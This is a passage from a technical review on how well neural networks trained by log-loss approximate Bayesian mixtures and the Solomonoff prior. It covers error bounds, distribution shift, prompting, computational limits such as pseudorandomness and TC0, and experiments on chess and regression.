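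The second term on the right is at most 1.45w. Dividing by w gives KL(μ‖π) ≤ log₂ 1/w + 1.45 + η/w. In the earlier example, this bound is about 10,500 bits instead of 16,600, which is still too large to be useful for a sequence of 256 symbols.

All these bounds require a finite η, and a predictor learned from limited data may not have one. Li and Teng give the example of a fair coin and a learner that can choose only between two predictors, one that is certain of a 0 and one that assigns probability 1/4 to a 1. If all m training flips are 0s, which happens with probability 2^−m, the learner chooses the first, and its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The expected gap is therefore infinite for every m. The theorems still hold, with different constants, if η instead bounds the squared error between ξ and π.

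With this measure, the part of the expected error due to a finite sample shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate in the proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every binary sequence of length 256 can occur, the bound becomes useful only after more than 2^500 training sequences.

### A correction to the loss decomposition

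*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* splits a network's expected loss on a source μ into three parts,

H(μ) + KL(μ‖M) + KL(M‖π),

where H(μ) is the entropy of the source, KL(μ‖M) is the regret of Solomonoff's predictor, and the last term is meant to be the cost of using the network in its place. The last term is wrong. The loss is an average over sequences from μ, so every part of it must be one too. The correct decomposition is

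H(μ) + KL(μ‖M) + E_μ[ log₂ M(x)/π(x) ].

KL(M‖π) averages the same logarithm over sequences from M, most of which look nothing like those from μ.

The example with 2^20 codes, using ξ in place of M, shows how much this matters. On the spoiled task, the entropy is zero, the mixture's regret is 20 bits and the correct last term is 236 bits, for a total of 256 bits. The published formula gives 20.0002 bits. A network that always assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 beats the mixture on the 0.9 coin, where the correct last term is negative. The published formula implies that no network can beat the mixture on any source, because its last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

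If we average over draws of μ from the prior, the correct term becomes KL(M‖π), so the published formula holds on average. The review adds that the approximation gap shrinks as networks become larger and more expressive. This may be true of KL(M‖π), but it doesn't imply that the loss on a given source decreases. The extra loss on one source can exceed KL(M‖π) by a factor of about 1/w, so averaging under M instead of μ hides the failure shown by the rare-prefix construction.

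### When the test tasks differ from the training tasks

Most tests fall between a single task and the full training distribution. Suppose a test draws tasks with new weights w′, each at most C times the task's training weight. Let ξ′ be the exact mixture for the new weights. Li and Teng prove that π's average loss exceeds that of ξ′ by at most 1.58(log₂ C + Cη) bits. Testing on a single task with training weight w means C = 1/w, which gives the single-task bound again. For C = 1 the bound is of order η, as in the average case.

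A large family of rare tasks can therefore have a good guarantee even when its individual members don't. If a million tasks each have a weight of one in a billion and the gap is 0.01 bits, the bound on the regret for any one task is about 16 million bits. Together the tasks make up a thousandth of the training distribution, so C is 1,000 for a test on the whole family, and the average excess over ξ′ is at most 32 bits.

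Giving the family more weight in training lowers the bound further. If it receives a fraction λ of the training sequences, C is at most 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and the same gap, the bound falls to about 5 bits. The other 90 per cent can come from the old distribution, for which the bound is about 0.26 bits. Li and Teng use this to explain why replaying old data during fine-tuning limits forgetting. They also see it as support for Grau-Moya and colleagues' proposal to combine program-generated data with real datasets. The argument depends on training reaching the same gap on the new mixture, which may be harder.

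Changing the universal machine is another shift of this kind. If translating programs between two machines adds c bits to their length, exact Solomonoff predictors for the two machines differ in loss by at most about c bits. For approximate predictors, C can be as large as 4^c. With c = 20 and a gap η of 0.01 bits, the term Cη is about 11 billion bits. The choice of machine therefore matters far more for an approximation than one would expect from the invariance theorem.

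Li and Teng also consider changing the training objective. If the training data have category labels, one can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. This limits the average excess within every category, however rare, and the network doesn't need the labels after training. One can also raise each sequence's total log-loss to a power p of at least 2 before averaging, so that large losses on rare sequences count for more. The term η/w then becomes (η/w)^(1/p). For p = 2, this reduces 10,486 to 102, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because η now measures excess in a different loss. ξ also doesn't minimise the new loss, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

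### Sources outside the task distribution

If a source has zero weight in training, η/w is infinite. But the proof of the single-task bound only requires a positive number w such that ξ(x) is at least wμ(x) for every sequence x, so the source doesn't have to be on the list of tasks. A network trained on one kind of switching coin therefore has some guarantee on others, though perhaps a very weak one.

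In 2023, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on partition tree weighting (PTW) data and tested them on sequences with a different switching pattern, in which segment lengths were uniformly random between 1 and 256. The networks did slightly better than the PTW algorithm. Those that had matched PTW most closely on its own data seemed the least robust, which makes sense because a network that copies PTW perfectly also copies its mistakes on data with other switching patterns. Networks trained on data from the LIN prior performed much like the LIN algorithm on the same test.

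Training on sequences of 256 symbols gives a network no information about what to predict after the 256th. Genewein and colleagues tested the PTW-trained networks on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. All of them fell further behind PTW as the sequences grew, but they still performed reasonably well, and the LSTMs with and without a stack did best. In an example of 512 symbols without a switch, the LSTM lost most around symbol 128, the most likely switch point in its training data, and around symbol 384, a multiple of 128. The transformer performed poorly from symbol 256 onwards.

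Part of this decline comes from the prior. Under PTW, the likely switch points depend on the total length, so a sequence of 512 symbols most often switches at 256, a switch point that never occurs in training on sequences of 256 symbols. In sequences that did switch there, the networks gave the switch a lower probability than PTW did. In sequences with no switch, every network except the transformer predicted better than PTW at that point. Networks trained on 32 symbols did worse on both shorter and longer sequences, as expected if the prior had changed.

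The Markov sources used by Grau-Moya and colleagues avoid this complication because their rules are the same at every position. Context tree weighting, the exact predictor, works at any length. Yet the transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024, as they did on program outputs, while the LSTMs deteriorated much less.

The likely cause, according to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, is the transformers' positional encodings, the numbers that represent each symbol's position. Beyond symbol 256 these take values that never occurred in training, whereas an LSTM applies the same update at every step. Encoding only the distances between symbols may not be enough, since the transformer that performed poorly in the switching experiment used such a scheme. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used small networks. Theory has not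 since provided guarantees for longer test sequences, which Li and Teng leave as an open problem.

### Selecting a task with a prompt

A Bayesian predictor treats the user's prompt as evidence about the task. In 2025, Genewein and colleagues asked when a prompt can make the predictor optimal for a chosen target. If the target is a single task with positive prior weight, a long enough prompt can concentrate the posterior on it. No prompt can make the predictor optimal for a target that requires behaviour unlike that of any training task. An unseen coin bias is not such a target if the training coins covered the whole range of biases.

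Prompting may also fail to produce a mixture of familiar tasks, such as the earlier coin that is equally likely to have bias 0.2 or 0.8. With a uniform prior over biases, the posterior after n flips has a single peak and variance at most 1/(4n), so it can't stay split between 0.2 and 0.8 as the prompt grows. Longer prompts with equal numbers of 0s and 1s make the predictor more certain that the bias is near 0.5, which the target rules out. Prompting can produce some mixtures, though. For example, if training used only coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt leaves both equally likely.

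Genewein and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then searched for prompts that would make them optimal for a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.2. None of the 64 possible six-flip prompts worked. After six flips with a single 1, the exact predictor gives another 1 a probability of 0.25, and after six 0s it gives 0.125. The prediction also keeps moving with each new flip, because six flips are weak evidence. After 300 flips with 60 ones, it would be 0.202, and another flip would hardly change it.

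Feeding the networks six arbitrary vectors tuned by gradient descent, instead of flips, made both networks optimal for the 0.2 coin. For the mixture, even 25 vectors were not enough, but retraining all the weights worked. Retraining works because it changes the prior, which a prompt can only update.

Vector prompts also brought an untrained transformer surprisingly close to optimal predictions for the two-coin mixture, but the predictions deteriorated quickly after 50 flips, the length used to tune the prompt. An untrained network hasn't learned any prior from data, so the success of a vector prompt is not by itself evidence of Bayesian updating.

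Solomonoff's M has no such restriction on mixtures. A prompt for the two-coin target can come from a source that picks one of the two coins at random for each segment of flips and makes each segment longer than the last. A program can simulate this source, so M includes it. After enough segments, M's predictions for the next one are close to those of the ideal predictor for the mixture. Genewein and colleagues extend this argument to any computable target, but the prompt must grow with the required accuracy and the length of the continuation. Whether a short prompt could do the same is an open problem.

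An approximate predictor has a weak guarantee after a long prompt, because a long prompt is a rare prefix. The total gap KL(ξ‖π) includes the gap after a prompt s, multiplied by ξ(s), so if the total is at most η, the gap after s can be as large as η/ξ(s). With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a particular sequence of 30 flips with six 1s has a probability of about one in 18 million. If η is 0.01 bits, the bound on the gap after this prompt is about 184,000 bits.

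The bound is much tighter if the network uses only the numbers of 0s and 1s, as the small recurrent network of Ortega and colleagues appeared to do. It then makes the same prediction after all 593,775 orderings of these flips. Together these orderings have a probability of 1/31, so the gap after any one of them is at most 0.31 bits. A low average loss doesn't ensure that a network ignores order, so this guarantee depends on what the network has learned to keep in its memory.

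## What a network of fixed size can represent

A network's amortisation gap can be small only if some setting of its weights closely approximates the Bayesian mixture ξ. To predict a coin of unknown bias, the network needs to count heads and tails and do one division. Approximating the Solomonoff prior M requires summarising what every program prints, which no network can do exactly. The most general limits on how closely a network can approximate ξ apply to every computable predictor. Stricter limits apply to predictors that run in a feasible time, and other limits apply to particular architectures.

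### Putnam's diagonal argument

Leike and Hutter's proof that M is incomputable uses an idea that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for calculating how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg reduces the attack to two demands that no prediction rule can meet together. The rule should converge to the truth on every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

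Putnam's proof uses the construction described earlier, which always picks the next symbol to be the one with the lower probability under the rule. Suppose ties go to 1. The KT estimator initially gives a 1 probability 0.5, so the first symbol is 1. The probability of another 1 is then 0.75, so the second symbol is 0. This returns the probability to 0.5, and the sequence continues 101010 forever. The KT estimator loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence. A rule that detects alternation would predict it, but the same construction produces a different sequence for that rule.

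The failing sequence for a recurrent network also eventually repeats, though usually with a very long period. If the network's memory holds b bits, it has at most 2^b states. Each state determines the network's best guess, and the next symbol is the opposite of that guess. The current state and that symbol together determine the next state, so the sequence repeats once a state recurs, which must happen within 2^b symbols.

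Carnap did not accept that a rule has to detect every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law that puts one colour at the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it. He was interested only in "laws of finite span", in which the probabilities depend on a fixed number of preceding symbols. These are Markov sources, which context tree weighting predicts well up to its maximum depth. The large transformer that matched context tree weighting therefore came close to what Carnap asked for, within that depth. Sterkenburg notes in *Universal Prediction* (2018) that Carnap also rejected the demand for computability, because inductive logic contains deductive logic, which is undecidable in a rich enough language.

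Putnam thought that scientists escape the diagonal argument because they can keep proposing new hypotheses. At each moment they use the first hypothesis on their list that fits the data, so they eventually settle on the true one if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that the comparison is unfair, because any specific method of this kind with a fixed way of generating hypotheses faces the same argument, and a Bayesian can add hypotheses too. A trained network can't add hypotheses while its weights stay fixed.

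### Legg's theorem

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so a more modest aim is to learn all the simple ones. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how complex a predictor must be to do this. Each of his predictors outputs a single guess for the next bit, and it learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

Some very simple predictors can learn complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

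The proof applies the diagonal construction to such a predictor p, which gives a sequence on which every guess p makes is wrong. The complexity of this sequence must therefore be more than n. But a short program can print the sequence by running p and flipping each guess, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. The complexity of p is therefore at least n, up to that constant.

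Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than this is enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever, and build this number into the predictor. To predict the symbol after the first k, the predictor does the following:

1. Run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols.
2. Keep the outputs that begin with the k symbols seen so far.
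3. Predict the next symbol of the first output that remains.

Programs that eventually stop may cause wrong predictions early on, but when k is large enough, only the h endless programs reach it. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. No general procedure can compute h, so we know that this predictor exists but cannot write it down. Legg shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what we can prove mathematically about such predictors.

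Legg's bound on description length is not very restrictive for neural networks. A million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network of this size learning every sequence that has a program of up to roughly that length. The obstacle is computation time, because Legg's predictor has to run about 10^301 programs in parallel to cover those of up to n = 1,000 bits.

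Legg notes that his theorem also holds for complexity measures that count computing time per symbol, because flipping a bit takes almost no computation. A program can generate a sequence that a network fails to predict by running the network once per symbol and outputting the opposite of its best guess. So no network can learn all sequences generated by programs that are at most slightly longer than its own description and use at most slightly more computation per symbol than its forward pass.

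### Pseudorandom sequences

Even a source with a short, fast program can be unpredictable in practice. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random key into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But modern cryptography relies on them, and several designs have withstood decades of attacks.

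Suppose a generator with a 5,000-bit program and a 128-bit key outputs a million bits. The program and key together form a 5,128-bit program for the output, so M's total log-loss on it is at most about 5,128 bits. An efficient predictor's total log-loss is about a million bits, the same as for random guessing.

A predictor can rarely save many bits on true coin flips. At most 2^(n−k) strings of n bits can each have a probability of 2^−(n−k) or more, so a predictor saves k bits or more on at most a fraction 2^−k of all strings. For k = 20, that is less than one string in a million. If an efficient predictor often saved 20 bits on the generator's output, we could tell this output from coin flips by computing the predictor's log-loss, and the generator would not be secure.

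A predictor with unlimited time could try every key. After a few hundred symbols, usually only one key would still fit, and the predictor could then predict the rest of the output with certainty. But trying all 2^128 keys would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

Like failures on other rare tasks, these may add little to the average gap KL(M‖π). Even a generator with a 30-bit program would add only about 0.001 bits at this length, though this would grow in proportion to the output's length. If secure generators exist, no feasible network is close to M on every simple source, but this alone doesn't rule out a network that is close on average.

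### Universal extrapolation and one-way functions

In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990), Impagliazzo and Levin showed that cryptography is the only obstacle of this kind. They proved that efficient universal prediction, which they call universal extrapolation, is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs, and any such function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator.

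Their target is M_T(x), a version of the Solomonoff prior in which the universal machine stops after T steps. If all easily computed functions are easy to invert, the following method estimates it:

1. Choose a random hash function that turns each short string r into a full-length input for the machine.
2. For each length of r in turn, search for a string whose input makes the machine print x. This search is an inversion problem, so it is feasible by assumption.
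3. Take the shortest length that works as an estimate of −log₂ M_T(x).

For example, if one input in a thousand makes the machine print x, we expect to need about a thousand random inputs to find one. Strings of ten bits supply 1,024 inputs, and −log₂(1/1,000) is also about ten. The estimate is within 3 bits for at least two thirds of the hash functions. Next-symbol probabilities need more precision because they are ratios of two such values. A related lemma gives M_T(x) to within a factor of 1 + ε, except on a share of sequences proportional to ε. This holds for sequences from any source that a program can sample within T steps, even if the predictor isn't given the source.

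The difficulty is specific to limits on time. Impagliazzo and Levin also describe a version of M with a limit on memory, which a program can compute using about the same amount of memory, though the computation may take time exponential in the memory limit.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a modern statement of the theorem. It defines universal extrapolation to mean that for every efficient sampler, there is an efficient algorithm that takes the sampler's output and returns a random input that could have produced it. Given the output, the returned input must have almost the same distribution as the true input, so the algorithm approximately samples from the posterior. If the output is the beginning of a sequence, continuing the sampler from the returned input gives a continuation drawn from approximately the posterior predictive. Amortised prediction for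 all efficient sources would therefore invert every candidate one-way function, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) connects the question to compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a set time. Universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when this quantity is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable fraction of strings.

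The obstacle remains even for some learning problems that ask for less than universal extrapolation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) compares five problems, starting with universal extrapolation, each no harder than the one before. The last requires only that a learner predict the labels of new examples slightly better than chance, when efficient programs generate both the labelling rule and the examples. An efficient learner for this last problem would break every one-way function, so if secure one-way functions exist, none of the five problems can be solved efficiently.

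As Goldberg and colleagues point out, this doesn't conflict with the success of machine learning in practice. The impossibility result concerns methods that work for all small Boolean circuits, and nobody has shown that practical methods do. Natural data may contain few sources whose structure is as hard to detect as a cipher's. Web text does include some encrypted strings and cryptographic hashes, and we can't expect a language model to predict those much better than by guessing.

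### Transformers of fixed depth

Architecture imposes further limits, even on problems that an ordinary program solves in a fraction of a second. A transformer processes all positions of the sequence in parallel in each layer, so the number of sequential steps is proportional to the number of layers, however long the sequence is.

Merrill and Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. Everything such a transformer can compute lies in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. TC0 includes counting, addition, multiplication and division, so the KT estimator falls within this limit.

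A transformer of fixed depth probably cannot track a changing arrangement over sequences of every length. Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a sequence swaps two of them. The cups have only 120 arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can follow them by applying one swap at a time. But Barrington showed in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC1, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups on sequences of every length. M would learn this source quickly, because a short program can print the swaps and occasionally the resulting arrangement.

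The result concerns unlimited lengths and doesn't rule out a transformer for sequences of up to 256 symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that few layers are enough to simulate an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each symbol acts as a rule that gives the next state for every current state. Neighbouring rules can be combined into one, and all the pairs can be combined in parallel. Each rule covers two symbols after one round and four after two, so 256 symbols take eight rounds and a million take 20.

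A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate many automata on sequences of any length. For example, it can tell whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s by counting them all at once instead of updating a state after each symbol. Liu and colleagues found that standard training can produce such shortcuts, but that they can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Pairwise combination also works for some exact Bayesian predictors. In a hidden Markov model with k states, each observed symbol corresponds to a k-by-k matrix of probabilities, and multiplying these matrices in order gives the posterior over the hidden state. The multiplications can be grouped in any way, so 256 observations again take eight rounds. A moderately deep transformer with enough precision can therefore compute the exact posterior, although the usual algorithm updates it one symbol at a time.

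### The Chomsky-hierarchy experiments

Networks can also fail on tasks they have the capacity to represent. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on the 15 algorithmic tasks that Grau-Moya and colleagues later used as a transfer test. Training inputs had at most 40 symbols and test inputs had up to 500, so a network had to learn a rule that works at any length.

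Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks that need more than a fixed number of memory states, but LSTMs solved tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on tasks such as reversing a string. Some networks fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on longer inputs, however much they were trained.

Transformers even did little better than chance at telling whether the number of b's is even. TC0 contains this task, so the failure doesn't prove that transformers can't represent it. Training may have found a solution that depends on the training lengths. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of architecture, training and length. The experiments date from 2022, but the limitation still stands in theory. In 2026, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites the study in describing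 even very large transformers as "not algorithmically universal", and gives their fixed context window as one example of how they remain bounded. This limitation matters for the universal limit because, as Grau-Moya and colleagues observe, any reasonable approximation of Solomonoff induction has to be at the top of the hierarchy.

### Chain of thought and looping

A transformer can compute more steps in sequence if it generates intermediate symbols and takes them as input before answering. This is called chain of thought, and each symbol adds a forward pass. A looped transformer instead passes its activations through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights.

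Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that the effect of chain of thought depends on the number of intermediate symbols. For an input of length n, a logarithmic number adds little, a linear number lets a transformer simulate any finite automaton, and a polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Their *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) showed that looping a block of layers about log n times is also enough to simulate finite automata and to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, which transformers of fixed depth probably can't do.

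In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal added blank symbols to the input instead, which give the transformer more room for parallel work. With polynomially many blanks and a fixed depth, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Extra width alone therefore doesn't replace extra depth. The results for an input of n symbols are:

| Computation before the answer | Problems within reach |
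|---|---|
| One forward pass of fixed depth | Only problems in TC0 |
| The same, with polynomially many blank symbols | Exactly TC0 |
| Layers looped about log n times | Include every automaton and connectivity |
| Chain of thought of about n symbols | Include every automaton |
| Chain of thought of polynomial length | Exactly polynomial time |

None of these additions removes the cryptographic limit. No polynomial-time predictor can predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator more than negligibly better than chance, and this includes a transformer that writes a polynomial number of intermediate symbols before each prediction.

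Chain of thought also complicates the training argument. If a network writes a text c before it predicts symbol a, the probability that it gives to a is

π(a | h) = Σ π(c | h) π(a | h, c), summed over all texts c it might write.

This combined predictor still has the lowest expected log-loss when it equals the Bayesian mixture ξ. But the sum over intermediate texts has far too many terms to compute, so training has to estimate it from samples. The training sequences also don't contain the intermediate text, so the network has to learn to produce useful text, either during this training or from other data. A looped transformer avoids both problems because its extra computation is deterministic.

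### Turing-completeness and finite precision

Several theorems show that neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite such theorems as evidence that networks can in theory perform universal computation, but warn that training may not make use of this ability in practice. The theorems also rely on idealised assumptions that no real network meets.

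In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine. Their network stores the contents of the tape in the digits of its activations, so a longer tape requires more digits. A 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits of tape. An LSTM with 256 memory units of 32 bits each can hold 8,192 bits, so it is an automaton with at most 2^8,192 states. The sequence it fails to predict therefore eventually repeats.

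Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer is Turing-complete if it has numbers of unlimited precision and may produce any number of intermediate symbols. Their proof doesn't apply to a single forward pass, which is how an ordinary transformer predicts the next symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on chain of thought is more realistic because it restricts both precision and running time, but it still requires a context window that grows with the length of the computation.

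Finite memory is not always a serious restriction. BrainPhoque's memory has 200 cells, each with 17 possible values, for a total of about 818 bits, which would fit into the memory of a small LSTM. Simulating one known program is therefore a modest task. Computing M is harder because a network has to take account of all the programs that fit the data.

### The cost of the bounded Solomonoff prior

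The bounded prior M_{s,L,n} is a finite function, so a large enough network can represent it. The simplest design gives each program of at most L bits its own group of units and uses each layer to simulate one step. After s layers, the network adds up the weights of the programs whose outputs match the history. Its width grows in proportion to 2^L and its depth in proportion to s.

With L = 20 and s = 1,000, there are about two million programs and two billion steps to simulate. Each further bit of program length doubles both numbers. BrainPhoque has 7^10, or about 282 million, programs of exactly ten instructions. At 818 bits for each program's cells, every layer would have to hold about 29 gigabytes. The network would have 1,000 layers, compared with six in the large transformer that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained.

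Programs that begin with the same bits can share computation, because they run identically until the machine reads the first bit that differs. Sharing reduces the work by a factor of about L/2 (ten for L = 20) if the machine spends the same number of steps on each bit and then stops. The saving is negligible if the machine does most of its work after reading the whole program.

Merging programs can save much more. Once two programs have printed the same symbols and reached the same internal state, they behave identically from then on, so one copy with their combined weight can replace both. LIN, the exact algorithm for switching coins, uses this to keep one hypothesis for each possible start of the current segment instead of one for each way of dividing the sequence. Random programs sometimes merge too, for instance when one raises a cell's value and then lowers it again, but different programs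 generally stay in different states.

The network could also avoid simulating the programs. Their outputs don't depend on the observed sequence, so training could in principle store them in the network's parameters. A forward pass would then only look up which stored outputs begin with the history and add up their weights, which removes the need for s layers. For binary outputs of 256 symbols, a table of these outputs takes at most 67 megabytes when L = 20 and at most 70 terabytes when L = 40. The real table would be smaller, since many random programs print the same output.

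A trained network probably combines simulation and storage, keeping common patterns in its weights and using some general rules for the rest. But if secure generators exist, no such scheme can predict well on every program using only resources polynomial in L, s and n. In the earlier example, once L reaches 5,128 bits, the list of programs includes the generator with each of its 2^128 keys. Each key gives a different output, and no efficient rule can replace storing these outputs.

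### Chess without search

Chess is an example of how much computation fits into a forward pass. Chess engines normally choose a move by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to judge positions and moves without this search. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* presents the result as a case of amortised planning.

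The training data came from 10 million games with about 530 million different positions. The engine Stockfish 16 evaluated the positions and their legal moves, and the transformers learned to predict its evaluations by minimising log-loss. The roughly 15 billion move evaluations, at 50 milliseconds each, took about 24 years of single-processor computing, all done before the trained network was used.

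The largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans. It also solved difficult puzzles that had not appeared in training. Memorisation can't explain this, because most positions after the opening were new to it. However, its rating against other chess programs was only 2,299, and it didn't fully match Stockfish's evaluations. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that a larger network or more data might close the gap, but doesn't rule out a limitation of the transformer itself. The design of the network clearly matters, since Monroe and Chalmers built transformers of comparable size with a position encoding made for chess, and these played better with less computation.

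The experiment provides limited evidence about next-symbol prediction because the transformer learned from a strong engine's evaluations of each position. Training on moves and results from ordinary games would instead have taught it to predict how people play, including their mistakes. The transformer also received one position at a time, with no hidden task to infer from a sequence, so the experiment measures how well a forward pass can imitate search, not how well it can approximate a Bayesian mixture.

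The review goes further and takes the result to confirm that log-loss forces a network to implement the algorithm behind its data. Strong but imperfect imitation doesn't establish this, since a network could reach similar evaluations by recognising patterns that usually go with good positions. Jenner and colleagues found that intermediate layers of a different chess network, Leela Chess Zero, represent future positions, which is some evidence of look-ahead. Nobody has fully analysed the networks of Ruoss and colleagues in this way.

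## Optimisation and limited data

Even if a network can represent the Bayesian mixture ξ, training still has to find the right weights from a limited number of sequences. The KL argument assumes that neither the search nor the limited data is a problem. In experiments since 2023, training has often stopped short of the minimum loss, and in some cases this made the network better at new tasks.

### Three parts of the amortisation gap

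Li and Teng attribute the gap KL(ξ‖π) to three causes. The representation part is the smallest gap any setting of the weights could achieve. The optimisation part is how far the trained network's average loss on the training sequences is above the lowest any setting could reach on them. The finite-sample part arises because the training sequences don't reflect ξ perfectly.

To see how the parts fit together, let ρ be the best predictor that the network can represent, L the expected loss and L̂ the average loss on the training sequences. Then

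L(π) − L(ρ) = [L̂(π) − L̂(ρ)] + [L(π) − L̂(π)] + [L̂(ρ) − L(ρ)].

The first bracket is at most the optimisation part, and the other two make up the finite-sample part. Adding the representation part, KL(ξ‖ρ), gives the whole gap. Li and Teng prove that, for any fixed margin, the probability that the gap exceeds the first two parts by more than that margin falls exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The rate depends on ξ and the sequence length, and can be extremely slow.

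If ξ is computable, fresh sequences give an estimate of the total gap, but separating its parts takes further experiments. The smallest gap across training runs is an upper limit on the representation part. If two runs of the same network start from different weights and one ends with a gap one bit larger, at least one bit of its gap is due to training, because the network can represent the better solution. On the partition tree weighting data, typical runs fell short of the best ones, so some of their gap came from optimisation. The finite-sample part appears as a difference between the loss on training sequences and on fresh ones, and it should shrink with more training data.

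For the Solomonoff prior M, nobody can compute the target, so the network's total gap is unknown. But if another predictor's average loss on fresh sequences is δ bits lower than the network's, the gap is at least δ.

### What a finite sample rewards

Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the predictor with the lowest loss on a fixed sample memorises it, giving each sequence a probability equal to its frequency in the sample and all other sequences zero probability.

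Suppose the sample consists of 64 million sequences of 256 coin flips, with biases drawn from the Beta(½,½) distribution. The memorising predictor loses at most 26 bits on an average training sequence, because 64 million is about 2^26. The Bayesian mixture loses about 146 bits. The useless predictor therefore has the lower training loss, by at least 120 bits per sequence. More data would remove this conflict only when the sample contained nearly every sequence likely to occur, and there are 2^256 binary sequences of this length.

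A network trained on a fixed sample is therefore useful only if it doesn't reach the minimum. It may be too small to reach it. Storing this sample would take almost eight billion bits, but the large transformer in the Markov experiments has roughly five million weights, or about 150 million bits, if its layers have the usual proportions. Training may also stop early, or it may favour simple solutions over a long list of exceptions.

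Grau-Moya and colleagues avoided this conflict by drawing fresh sequences, so each update follows an unbiased estimate of the slope of the true expected loss. The number of updates still limits the amount of data, which makes the finite-sample part hard to distinguish from the optimisation part.

### Programs that training never draws

Fresh sequences do not guarantee that every task appears. In the 64 million draws of each training run, a program with prior weight w should appear about 64,000,000 × w times:

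| Prior weight of the program | Expected number of draws | Chance of at least one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 61 | almost 100% |
| 2^−26 | 0.95 | 61% |
| 2^−30 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 2^−40 | 0.00006 | 0.006% |

With seven equally likely instructions, a particular BrainPhoque program of nine instructions should appear between one and two times, and one of ten has a 20 per cent chance of appearing. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of draws required, so reaching 50-bit programs would take about 17 million times as much training.

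This calculation concerns individual programs, but the network is trained only on their outputs. A long program that prints 256 ones may never be sampled, but its output will still appear many times in training because shorter programs print the same thing. Failing to sample a program therefore matters only if its output is also rare. Even if such a program is sampled once, it may have little effect on the network, since its output is one of 128 sequences in a single update.

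Any success a network has on outputs it never saw must come from generalisation, which the KL argument does not explain. Researchers have studied this generalisation by training networks on a limited set of tasks from a known family and testing them on the rest.

### Regression with a fixed set of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression in eight dimensions, where each task is a list of eight coefficients. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each an input vector with its noisy target value, and predicts each target from the examples before it. The training loss is the squared error, which is lowest for the posterior mean.

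Raventós and colleagues kept the set of tasks fixed but generated new sequences from them throughout training. The memorising solution, which is the exact predictor for those tasks alone, therefore minimises the training loss. The generalising solution is ridge regression.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising solution, predicting well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it performed more like ridge regression, and at about 32,000 it matched ridge regression on new tasks. The memorising solution was still much worse than ridge regression at this point, so the transformer's improvement was not due to the two solutions becoming similar.

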